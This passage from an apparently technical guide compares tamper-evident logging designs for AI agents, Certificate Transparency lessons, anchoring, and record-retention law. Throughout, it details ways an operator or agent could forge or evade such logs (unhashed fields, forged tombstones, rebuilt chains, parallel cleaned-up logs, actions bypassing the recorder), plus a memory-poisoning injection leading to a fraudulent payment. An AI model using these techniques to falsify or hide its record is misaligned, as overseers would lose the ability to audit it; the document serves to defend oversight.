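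The other two designs, Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* and *AIVS* by Stone (2026), are Internet-Drafts and not yet standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It expires after six months at most, and submission doesn't imply IETF endorsement. The IETF's tracker listed the first versions of both drafts as individual submissions with no publication stream. The current version of *Agent Audit Trail* dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027, while that of *AIVS* dates from 4 September 2026 and expires on 8 March 2027. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which W3C lists Stone as co-chairing, uses *AIVS* as a starting point for discussion.

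In Sharif's format, each record contains the hash of the complete record before it, so no hash covers the last record. If the four-entry log used this format without signatures, someone could rewrite the agent's final report and the log would still pass verification. Signatures are optional, and the draft's signing procedure uses the agent's own key, although Sharif recommends a separate recorder with its own key for higher levels of trust.

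Sharif also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, for privacy. The log contains only their hashes, so anyone who wants to keep the text must store it in a separate system. If somebody deletes that text, the chain remains valid, but an investigator can see only that the agent called the shell with some arguments and got some result.

Legally required deletions create another gap. The operator replaces the erased record with a "tombstone" that contains the original's hash, and the verifier accepts the resulting break. But anyone with write access could replace the record of experiment 6's timeout with a tombstone and cite privacy law. The tombstone keeps the old signature, but that signature covers the deleted text, so it doesn't identify who authorised the deletion. An operator who uses this format should require a separate signature on every tombstone.

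Stone's format packs a session into one file containing the log, a signature, a public key and a script that checks them. According to the draft, anyone can use it to verify that every action is "accounted for and unmodified". But the hash for each action covers only seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. Stone left out the inputs, outputs and errors so that software can shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain.

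This is a serious weakness for the classifier run. Someone could change the output of experiment 14 from 79 to 84 percent, or delete the error from experiment 6 so that it no longer looks like a failure, and the script would still print "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified." The recorder could avoid this by removing passwords and then hashing what remains. It could also store a hash of the full output as one of the protected fields before shortening the output.

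The signature covers a fingerprint of the whole session, but the draft's verification steps never recompute that fingerprint from the log. Software that followed only those steps would accept a shortened or rebuilt log alongside the old signature. The reference software may do more than the steps require, so a buyer should test whether it rejects such logs.

Stone acknowledges that an agent in control of its own logging could invent a consistent session, that no outside party confirms the recorded times, and that nothing ties the public key to a known person or company. A forger could therefore sign an invented session with a new key and include that key in the file, and could also add a script that always reports success. A recipient should get the verification software and the public key from somewhere other than the file, and shouldn't run a script supplied by the party under investigation.

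| Design | What the hash of an entry covers | Changes that can pass its check |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | The whole event and the previous hash | Missing tail, rebuilt chain |
| Sharif | The whole record, with inputs and outputs only as hashes | Without signatures: edited last record, rebuilt chain. With or without: unauthorised tombstone |
| Stone | Seven fields | Edited inputs, outputs or errors; with only the listed steps, a missing tail or rebuilt chain |
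| waxseal without seals | A header with the hash of the content | Missing tail, rebuilt chain |

### When an honest log fails

A hash depends on a record's exact bytes, so two programs can compute different hashes for the same data. For example, `{"attempt":14,"score":84}` and `{"score":84,"attempt":14}` differ only in the order of their fields, but their hashes don't match. Programs therefore need a *canonical* form, with fixed rules for field order, spacing and number formatting. Sharif requires a published one, RFC 8785, and forbids any other.

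Stone specifies sorted fields and no spaces but doesn't say how to write numbers, and the hashed fields include a time with a decimal fraction. If the time falls exactly on a second, Python's standard library writes it with ".0" and JavaScript's omits the ".0". With times recorded to the microsecond, this would affect about one entry in a million. A JavaScript verifier would then report tampering in an untouched log, and its developers would have trouble reproducing the problem.

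Careless serialisation can also hide tampering. The March 2026 version of Stone's draft joined the fields with colons before hashing them. A "read" action by a tool called "file:delete" and a "read:file" action by a tool called "delete" both become "read:file:delete", so the two records have the same hash if their other fields match. The current version fixes this, but the fix changes the hash of every record, so a verifier has to read the version number in the session file to know which rule to apply. The draft's sample file still has the version number 1.0, which belongs to the old rule. A developer who copies it could produce logs that correct verifiers reject.

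Format changes have caused trouble in practice too, according to waxseal's developer. One production system began hashing additional fields without marking which entries used the new format, and every old entry then failed verification. In August 2026, a release of the agent-memory tool beads accidentally changed its database format. When its developers went back to the earlier version, that version would not open databases that the newer one had already converted.

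In waxseal, each entry identifies the format used to hash it. If the verifier doesn't recognise the format, it reports the entry as unverifiable rather than broken. Sharif's draft instead requires software to flag any mismatch as tampering, even though it lists crashes and storage faults among the causes. Staff who see that alarm after every software update will soon stop investigating it.

Someone who edits an entry could also change its format label to one that doesn't exist, so that verification reports the entry as unverifiable rather than broken. An operator should therefore keep a list of every format its recorders have used, and investigate an unverifiable entry as it would a broken one if the entry's format isn't on the list.

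Parallel agents cause another kind of false alarm. Suppose two sub-agents finish experiments at the same moment, both read 51d8... as the latest hash, and both add an entry that follows it. The chain now has two branches, and a verifier designed for a single branch will report a break. To prevent this, the recorder has to read the latest hash and add the new entry in one step that no other writer can interrupt. waxseal does this with a lock on the file or database. A single recorder process that handles entries one at a time also works.

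Sharif instead gives each parallel path its own session and chain, and requires the parent's log to refer to each new session. This avoids waiting, but the chains no longer establish the order of events across agents. The reference also doesn't include the sub-agent's last hash, which doesn't exist yet when the work starts. The parent should record that hash when the sub-agent finishes, because otherwise someone could rebuild the sub-agent's chain without affecting the parent's.

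Some entries never reach the chain. waxseal's connections to agent tools let the agent continue when a write fails, and the next successful entry follows the last one stored, so the chain shows no gap. The library counts lost writes separately and distinguishes a count of zero from a missing count. An operator who wants the agent to wait until the recorder has stored an entry would have to change this behaviour.

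### Chains that nobody verifies

Crosby and Wallach state the basic condition: "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." If a recorder knows that nobody will compare a particular root with later ones, it can rewrite the entries behind that root without being caught. If auditors check a random 5 percent of roots, a recorder that contradicts one root escapes detection 95 percent of the time, while one that contradicts sixty escapes about 5 percent of the time (0.95^60). Random checks therefore help against repeated tampering but are a poor defence against a single important edit, such as removing an embarrassing experiment.

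There's little reason to check only a sample of a chain of ordinary size. A scheduled program on another machine can check the whole chain every night and confirm that it still contains the last hash from the night before. This catches a rebuilt chain as well as a broken one, as long as whoever edits the log can't also edit the saved hashes. Outside parties can also keep copies of those hashes.

The operator should also test the verifier, since one that never fails may not be checking much. These changes, each made to a fresh copy of a real log, cover the main weaknesses:

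| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Alter one digit in a tool's output | Fails at that entry |
| Remove a timeout from the middle of the log | Fails at the next entry |
| Remove the last entry | Fails against the saved hash or the expected count |
| Alter an early entry and rebuild all later hashes | Fails against the saved hash |
| Alter an entry and give it an unknown format label | Reports the entry as unverifiable and alerts someone |
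| Update the recorder and leave the old entries alone | Passes |

Stone's format would miss the altered digit, and a hash chain alone would miss the removed last entry. The operator should repeat the test after each update to the recorder or verifier, using logs from before and after the update.

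## Publishing commitments so that outsiders can check the record

An operator that controls the log, the signing keys and every saved hash can replace them all and hand over a record that passes every check in the previous section. *Anchoring* guards against this by depositing the latest hash of the record with an independent party. The deposited hash is called a *commitment* because it commits the operator to the record's contents without disclosing them. If the operator later changes an entry that the hash covers, the record will no longer match the deposited hash, which the operator can't edit.

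Anchoring protects against substitution but not loss. If the operator deletes the log and nobody else has a copy, the deposited hash shows that a record existed, but not what was in it.

### How much an interval leaves exposed

If an agent makes 30 recorded actions a minute and its recorder deposits the latest hash every ten minutes, the log contains 300 entries that no deposited hash covers just before each deposit. Whoever controls the log could replace all 300 unnoticed. Depositing every minute lowers this maximum to 30, while depositing once a day raises it to 43,200. The maximum matters more than the average because someone who plans ahead can act just after a deposit and have nearly the whole interval to alter the log.

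The interval between anchors can also depend on what the agent does. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe *AuthGuard-R*, a design for robots that take their plans from a language model. They suggest anchoring after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment, but consider one anchor at the end of each mission enough for a low-risk simulator.

Suppose the agent deletes a customer database at 10:03, three minutes after the last deposit. On the ten-minute schedule, the operator has seven minutes to replace the entry for the deletion and the 90 or so entries before it. Making a deposit right after the deletion cuts that to seconds. Depositing the start entry before the deletion runs is safer still, because the deletion might disable the recorder. The agent then has to wait for a receipt, which is tolerable for a few risky actions an hour but probably not for 30 actions a minute.

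Anchoring only around risky actions requires someone to decide in advance which actions are risky, and an agent can do harm through a series of harmless-looking steps, such as reading hundreds of customer files one at a time. Outsiders also can't tell whether a deposit is missing or no risky actions occurred. An operator should therefore make deposits on a fixed schedule, even when the agent is idle, so that a missing deposit is a warning, and add deposits before and after each high-risk action.

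### Why web certificates have public logs

The best-tested system for this kind of outside checking comes from web security. Browsers rely on *certificates*, signed statements from companies called certificate authorities that a key belongs to a particular website. A browser generally accepts a certificate for any site from any authority it trusts, so a site's owner may never learn that another authority has issued a certificate for the site to an impostor.

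This happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report for the Dutch government, reconstructs the break-in. The intruder entered the network on 17 June and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which attackers used for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, before someone posted the certificate publicly on 28 August.

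The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but couldn't establish whether there were more. DigiNotar had generally kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found evidence of tampering. They could still use suspicious entries as clues, but they couldn't conclude from a lack of such entries that nothing had happened. They also found serial numbers that didn't match DigiNotar's official records, which suggested that the intruder had issued other certificates that nobody had seen.

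Google engineers submitted the first draft of Certificate Transparency the following year. It doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but it puts certificates in public logs where the site's owner can find them. It works like this:

1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate.
2. The authority submits a preliminary version to several logs run by different organisations.
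3. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, its operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time.
4. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate.
5. A visitor's browser checks the timestamps before it accepts the certificate.
6. Log watchers download new entries, check that the log has only grown, and search for names that concern them.

Step 5 gives authorities a reason to cooperate. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the timestamps must come from logs run by different operators. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements, so a certificate from an authority that skips the logs is nearly useless to the customer who bought it.

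A timestamp is only a log's promise to add an entry, though. Hardenize, a security-monitoring company, points out that an authority and two log operators could collude to produce a certificate that has valid timestamps but never appears in public. Older logs have up to 24 hours to add an entry, while Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows a newer type of log no more than a minute. According to Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, these newer logs return a timestamp only after they have added the certificate, which makes submission slightly slower but removes a common cause of log failures. A service that takes deposits from agents' recorders should work the same way, so that a receipt means the hash is already in the log.

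### When one log has two histories

A log operator regularly signs a *tree head*, which contains the number of entries and the root of the log's Merkle tree. A dishonest operator could maintain two trees, showing the victim's browser one that contains a rogue certificate and the site's owner one that doesn't. The inclusion and consistency proofs for each tree would still verify.

People can catch this by comparing the tree heads they have received. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator has kept two histories, and the operator can't disown its signatures. If the numbers of entries differ, either person can ask for a proof that the larger tree extends the smaller one, which the operator won't be able to produce. This works only if someone can compare the two heads, so an operator that can keep the victim and the owner from sharing theirs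 can maintain both histories.

A *witness* makes the separation harder. This is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it countersigned and countersigns a new one only if the new tree extends the old one. Clients then reject any head without enough countersignatures. With *n* witnesses, of whom *f* are dishonest, and a requirement of *k* countersignatures, the honest witnesses can each support only one history, while the dishonest ones can support both. Two histories can therefore both gather enough countersignatures only if

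2k ≤ n + f.

If a log needs signatures from three of its five witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough to allow two conflicting versions of the log to be signed. Requiring four signatures raises that number to three, but the log then stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

Contradictory tree heads have also come from simple mistakes. Slides published by transparency.dev, a site about transparency logs, list a 2016 case in which an operator reused a log's key for a test log. In 2020, two logs published inconsistent heads after an operator connected a test log to the live system's database. Newer log software can detect reused keys and refuse a second writer. A company could easily make the same mistake by testing a new recorder with a copy of the production settings.

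### What watchers have found in the logs

In 2015, the certificate authority Symantec admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, including one for google.com. Sleevi (2015) recounts in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then used the public logs to find, within minutes, several more questionable certificates that Symantec's own investigation had missed. Symantec carried out another audit and found 164 more, covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

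A later case went less well. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service for looking up website addresses run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare hadn't authorised any of them. Fina attributed them to internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. But the first public report came more than 18 months after the first certificate, even though the certificates were in the logs and Cloudflare sells a service that monitors those logs for its customers.

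Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains why the company missed the certificates. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses. It also lacked good filters for the huge number of certificates that Cloudflare legitimately obtains, and because of the noise, staff hadn't switched on alerts for all the company's domains. Staff then misjudged two reports in a row that outsiders sent through Cloudflare's disclosure programme. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, since most of the programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require logged certificates. Fina, which issued them, could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would have worked just as well with those programs.

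### How logs fail

A log can become useless without anyone attacking it. In the certificate log Yeti 2022, one bit flipped in the hash of entry 65,562,066, and the operator built the wrong hash into the tree and signed the result. Andrew Ayer, who monitors certificate logs, explained on a public mailing list that the log could never recover. To make the entries match the signed tree heads, the operator would have needed to find a certificate that hashed to the corrupted value, which would mean breaking the hash function. Ayer advised authorities to stop using the log at once.

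Other logs have lost data. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reported that entries were missing from the Nessie 2025 log after its database became overloaded, and recommended retiring the log. A few months later, Ayer noticed missing data in a new Cloudflare log. Cloudflare withdrew its request for Chrome to accept that series of logs (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*).

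The web mostly survives such failures because each certificate has timestamps from more than one log. An operator of AI agents should likewise deposit each hash in two places. Before the recorder deposits a hash, a second machine should recompute it from the stored entries, because a flipped bit could make an untampered record look forged permanently.

### What agents' records have in common with certificates

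Some later logs are closer to what overseeing agents requires. In *key transparency*, a messaging service logs which encryption key belongs to each user, so that it can't quietly substitute a key and read someone's messages. In *software transparency*, a publisher logs the hash of each release. The Go programming language uses such a log, and its tools normally refuse a public package whose hash doesn't match the logged one. In both cases, ordinary software can do much of the checking, so nobody has to read alerts.

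An operator of AI agents could use a software log directly, by publishing in it the hash of each version of its recorder. An investigator could later check the recorder on the machine against the published hash. Adapting Certificate Transparency to a log of the agents' actions is harder, for three reasons.

Unlike certificates, which are public, transcripts contain customers' data, passwords and trade secrets, so the operator can publish only their hashes. Even a hash can reveal what an entry says. If an entry contains only "Experiment 14 scored" and a whole percentage, anyone who has its hash can hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. The recorder should therefore add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that value only to people entitled to see the entry. If extra deposits follow high-risk actions, their timing can also let the public count those actions.

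The owner of google.com wants to know about false certificates for google.com and can easily recognise one. A stranger looking at a list of agents' hashes can check that it has only grown, but can't tell whether an entry records routine work or a disaster. There may be nobody who both cares about the entries and can understand them. Cloudflare had the motive, the expertise and its own monitoring service, and still missed twelve false certificates, so volunteers are unlikely to do better with hashes. An operator should name the watcher in advance, perhaps in a contract with a customer, an insurer or an auditor, and agree how often it will check.

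A log proves that somebody submitted an entry and that the log has kept it, but not that the operator submitted every action. Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because browsers reject unlogged certificates, but a shell command works whether or not anyone has logged it. Operators can create a similar check where an agent deals with other systems. For example, a supplier's ordering system could automatically reject any agent's order that arrives without a receipt from an agreed log. Nothing comparable protects the record of what an agent does on its own machine.

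### Agent Flight Recorder

Two designs from 2026 apply these ideas to agents. The Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, is meant for disputes between organisations, such as when one company's agent delegates a task to another's and something goes wrong. Its threat model is an attacker who takes over the machine at some point and then tries to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people.

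The recorder hash-chains the events and groups them into batches, by default 100 at a time. It builds a Merkle tree over each batch and combines the tree's root M with the value R from the batch before:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

It then publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and that no single company can easily rewrite. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches the remaining record. The operator keeps the events encrypted, each with its own key, so an auditor looking into three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else.

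Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing those at the last entry. The recorder caught all of them when it also used Merkle trees. Only the version with anchoring detected a second history, because each history was consistent by itself. The full version took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds.

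They also measured the computing fee for 100 deposits on a test network and projected prices. By their figures, a deposit would cost $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or about a fifth of a cent on a "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum. For the agent with 30 actions a minute, running all day, this gives:

| Deposit interval | Most entries exposed | Layer 2, per day | Ethereum, per day |
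|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | $19.83 | $59,486 |
| 1 minute | 30 | $3.30 | $9,914 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | $0.33 | $991 |
| 1 day | 43,200 | less than 1 cent | $6.89 |

The prices assume fixed network fees and ether at $2,500, so the ratios are more reliable than the amounts.

The evaluation is narrower than the paper's claims. Nearly all the events were synthetic, and the 38 real ones came from five coding runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that, of the configurations they evaluated, only blockchain anchoring lets a neutral party verify the record, but they didn't build a version with a timestamping service or a transparency log for comparison.

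They acknowledge the design's limits. The recorder isn't designed to capture every action, and an action that bypasses it leaves no trace. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working without anchors. An operator could also delay its deposits on purpose, and only an outside watcher would notice. As a partial remedy for missing actions, they propose running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that outsiders can compare it with a published version. The recorder also deliberately omits the model's reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because providers may prohibit logging it. An investigator would therefore lose what is often the only evidence of an abandoned plan.

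### Right to History

Zhang's "right to history" is the principle that individuals are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own hardware, where no provider keeps a log for them. PunkGo, the small trusted recorder described earlier, implements this with a Merkle log in the style of Certificate Transparency.

In one test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five entries directly in its database. The changed entry no longer matched the original root. In another test, a separately written verifier accepted inclusion proofs for all ten entries in a log, and the log passed a consistency check after it grew by five entries. A proof for a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes, small enough to attach to an email or an order as a receipt.

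The current version of PunkGo scales poorly. Making that proof took 19 milliseconds, and the time grows in proportion to the log because PunkGo first loads every stored hash. It does the same whenever it adds an entry, which made a planned test with 100,000 entries impractical. An agent making 30 actions a minute would reach that number in about two and a third days. Zhang describes the fix as an engineering task, which seems right.

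The more serious gap for an investigator is that PunkGo doesn't log refused actions. Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of which targeted areas that were off limits, and the log contained only the 15 permitted ones. PunkGo also omits any action that exceeds the agent's resource budget. Zhang defends these omissions as a deliberate trade-off and mentions logging refusals as an optional extension, but an overseer would want to know if an agent repeatedly attempted forbidden actions. Anyone who adopts the design should switch that extension on, or build it.

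PunkGo doesn't yet anchor its log with an outside party. If a user and a software vendor disputed what an agent had done, the vendor could claim that the user, who has administrator rights, had rebuilt the log. PunkGo can already export signed tree heads in a standard format. Depositing them with an outside party would settle that argument for every entry made before the latest deposit.

### Where to deposit the hash

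An operator can send its commitments to a *timestamping service*, a transparency log, a blockchain, or a regulator or auditor who just stores them. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time and returns the result.

| | Timestamping service | Transparency log | Blockchain | Regulator or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom outsiders must trust | The service, not to backdate | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | The network, to keep running and not reverse old entries | The recipient, to keep every deposit and stay independent |
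| Cost | Low | Low if a suitable log exists, much higher to run one | About $0.33 a day on layer 2 at ten-minute intervals | Mostly staff time |
| Delay | Usually seconds | Up to a minute under the newer certificate rules, 24 hours under the older ones | Usually seconds to minutes, longer when the network is busy | Whatever the parties agree |
| Who sees hashes and times | The service | Anyone who can read the log | Everyone, permanently | The recipient |

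All four recipients can fail to detect an operator that keeps two logs from the start, one honest and one cleaned up, and deposits hashes for both. After an incident, the operator could produce the cleaned-up log with a full set of genuine receipts. A timestamping service offers no protection, because it usually has no reason to connect the two sets. On a blockchain, the operator could use two accounts. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require each recorder to publish its identity separately, and treat conflicting deposits under one identity as evidence of misbehaviour. This means the parties still have to agree before any dispute which account counts, although the paper presents a blockchain as needing no prior agreement on whom to trust. The operator should also register one name for each recorder with the other recipients, and number each recorder's deposits.

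Bindschaedler and colleagues consider locked storage and a hash chain enough for internal audits. They acknowledge that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor, and recommend blockchains only for parties with no common intermediary. Most operators know in advance who might question their records, whether a customer, an insurer or a regulator, so few should need a blockchain. A reasonable default is to send each hash to both an auditor and a timestamping service. The auditor can notice missing or duplicate deposits, and the service's signature protects the operator if the auditor loses its files.

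## Setting how long records are kept and what may be deleted

An auditor can store a deposited hash indefinitely at almost no cost or risk, but storing the transcript it was computed from is harder to justify. An investigator would like the operator to keep everything, since nobody knows in advance which abandoned attempt will matter. But an agent that answers customers' emails copies their names and complaints into its transcript, and one that deploys software may print a password or a trade secret. Ezell and colleagues list reasoning text and browser history among records that help investigators but may be sensitive.

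The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, tells organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Security is another reason to delete records, because a thief who steals a complete archive gets everything the agents have read. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could attack a company that must report incidents purely to get its confidential information into the report. Cost is a weaker reason to delete than privacy or security, provided the operator stores the record sensibly.

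### How much space a full record takes

Suppose a run makes 200 model calls and its context grows evenly to 200,000 tokens, so each call adds 1,000. At about 4 bytes a token, storing each token once takes 0.8 MB. If the harness instead saves the full context at every call, it stores 1,000 tokens for the first call, 2,000 for the second and so on:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens,

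or about 80 MB. At 10,000 runs a day, six months of records take up roughly 1.5 TB with the first method and 146 TB with the second. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, that is about $30 a month against $2,900.

The smaller archive still holds enough to reconstruct the model's context at each call. Between compactions, each context is the previous one plus new messages, so the entry for a call needs only pointers to the previous call and the new messages, and a hash of the full context. An investigator can rebuild the context and check it against the hash. These hashes add 6,400 bytes per run. After a compaction, the harness has to store the new context in full.

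The sum leaves out file versions, screenshots and any tool output that the harness trimmed before the model saw it, all of which can be large. Storing each token once also makes deletion easier. If a customer's address enters the context at call 21, the larger archive contains 180 copies of it, one for each call from 21 to 200, and the operator has to find them all when the customer asks for deletion.

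### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes logging duties on *high-risk* systems. These are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties would usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that tunes an image classifier.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the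 people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't forbid overwriting or altering entries.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the matching rule for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Claude Code's default deletion after 30 days would be too early for a system subject to these duties.

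These duties don't apply yet. According to the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Older documents, including the March 2026 version of Sharif's log format, give August 2026 as the start date. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

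Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. A provider might therefore have to explain an incident before the Act requires it to keep the logs. But the rules that define high-risk systems also start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear who must report incidents before then.

### When six months is too short

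Pustozerova and colleagues object that six months may pass before anyone recognises a compromise built up in small steps. Suppose a malicious web page gets an agent to save a note in January that a supplier will soon change banks. In March, another page supplies the new account number, and on 20 August the agent pays an invoice into that account. An operator that deletes everything after six months would still have the March entry, but not the January note that made it look like a routine update.

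The objection is sound, but keeping every transcript for years to meet it would be a heavy burden. No one knows what period would be enough, either. Pustozerova and colleagues treat how much activity operators must log before and after an incident as an open question.

Much of the difficulty comes from counting the six months from the day the recorder wrote the entry. The January note could still influence the agent in August because it was still in the memory file. The operator should therefore keep a memory file's history for as long as the agent uses the file, and for at least six months afterwards. That history should include the source of each note, such as the web page the agent had just read. Even if an agent rewrites a 25-kilobyte file ten times a day, a year of complete versions takes only about 91 MB.

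For everything else, the operator can delete the text after some months and keep a short entry with the time, attempt number, status and hashes. At 512 bytes an entry and 200 entries a run, 10,000 runs a day produce about 374 GB a year. The entries would still show that an agent failed nineteen times before it succeeded, though not what it tried. As soon as anyone suspects an incident, the operator should suspend deletion for every run that might be connected with it.

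### Two older rules on overwriting

The AI Act leaves open whether an operator may overwrite a record during the six months, but US drug and securities regulators have dealt with that question for decades.

Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations covers electronic records that companies must keep under the agency's rules. *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trail of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. It adds that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

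Buta, writing on the blog of ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, complains that many teams reduce the audit-trail requirement to logging who changed what, and when. For an agent's plan file, that would produce lines such as "agent-7 changed plan.md at 10:14", but the old plan would be gone. If the plan file counted as a required record, the rule's wording would require all its earlier versions to stay readable, including those a script replaced. Enforcement is looser, though. According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide, the agency uses its discretion in enforcing the audit-trail provisions, while the underlying duties to keep records still apply.

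From 1997, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers and dealers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Since the 2022 amendments, the rule has also allowed systems whose records can be changed, provided that the system keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion and can recreate the original record.

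The SEC explained the change in the Federal Register (2022). Brokers constantly updated their working systems, and many kept a separate WORM archive only to satisfy the rule. Even SEC staff usually requested records from the working systems, and turned to the archive when they suspected alteration. Some industry groups wanted a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted examiners to be able to test whether a firm can produce a changed or deleted record in its original form. An operator can run the same test on an agent by picking a file it has rewritten and asking for the first version.

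The amended rule does not require a trail for drafts, which is an important gap for agents. The SEC's proposal would have required firms to be able to recreate "interim iterations" of a record. After commenters asked when the trail had to begin and whether it covered drafts, the SEC deleted the phrase and replied that the trail covers only the final records its rules require. It gave the example of the blotter, a daily list of a broker's trades. A system may update the list all day without a trail because the rule requires only the finished daily record.

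If regulators treated an agent's plan file in the same way, the twenty plans from the classifier example would fare as follows.

| Event | Part 11 | 17a-4 with WORM storage | 17a-4 with a trail of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent replaces its first nineteen plans | All nineteen stay readable | May be lost, as drafts | May be lost, as drafts |
| The agent finishes the plan | Kept | Kept and locked | Kept |
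| Someone edits the finished plan a month later | Old and new text, with the time | The storage refuses the edit | Old and new text, with the time |

A firm could therefore follow Rule 17a-4 exactly and preserve only "Best: no. 14, 84%". An operator that borrows the rule should specify that the record begins with the agent's first write to the file.

It should also require the agent's identity. One commenter had pointed out that programs, rather than people, often make changes. The final rule covers automated changes but requires an identity only when an individual made the change.

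Both rules can require much longer retention than the AI Act. *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*, from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, requires some records to be kept for at least six years, and in an easily accessible place for the first two years. Six years of records from the 10,000 daily runs would take up 17.5 TB with the compact method and about 1,750 TB with full contexts.

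### Deleting text without breaking the record

In a simple hash chain, each hash covers the text of its entry directly, so a verifier can't recompute the hash once the text is gone. The recorder can avoid this by hashing in two steps. Let *rᵢ* be a random value of 32 bytes, and let *headerᵢ* contain the time, attempt number, status and other details that the operator intends to keep. The recorder computes

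cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ textᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ headerᵢ ‖ cᵢ).

To delete the text, the operator removes textᵢ and rᵢ but keeps the header and cᵢ. The chain still passes verification because hᵢ depends on the text only through cᵢ. The operator then adds a new entry that identifies the deleted text, the reason for the deletion and the person who approved it. If an agent failed twice to issue a refund before it succeeded, the headers still show both failures after the customer's details are deleted.

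As with published hashes, the random value stops anyone from recovering a short text by guessing. Without it, a modern graphics card could try all one billion possible US social security numbers in about a second. The March version of Sharif's format hashes inputs and tool parameters with SHA-256 to protect privacy, but it adds no random value, so short ones get little protection.

Destroying rᵢ also limits what investigators can prove. If the customer later produces a copy of the deleted text, and the customer or an auditor still has rᵢ, an investigator can hash the two together and confirm that the copy is genuine. Without rᵢ, the investigator can show that an entry with this header stood at this point in the log, but can never prove what the entry contained. The operator therefore has to decide before each deletion whether anyone should keep the random value. Anyone who keeps it can also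 test guesses about the deleted text, so the choice depends on how sensitive that text is.

Text can't be deleted from locked storage, and deleting it from many backups is slow. In those cases, the recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key before storing it, and compute the chain over the encrypted text. Destroying an entry's key then makes every copy of that entry unreadable at once, while the chain stays valid. The Agent Flight Recorder already gives each event its own key, so it could support this. At 32 bytes each, the keys for six months of entries from the 10,000 daily runs would take up about 12 GB.

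The keys have to be in storage that the operator can erase, so an agent or administrator who wiped the key store would make the whole log unreadable, and every check on the chain would still pass. The key store therefore needs its own access controls and a rule that two people approve each deletion. Its backups must be kept only briefly, because anyone with a surviving copy of a key can still decrypt the records it protects. The encrypted text also reveals the approximate length of the original unless the recorder pads it.

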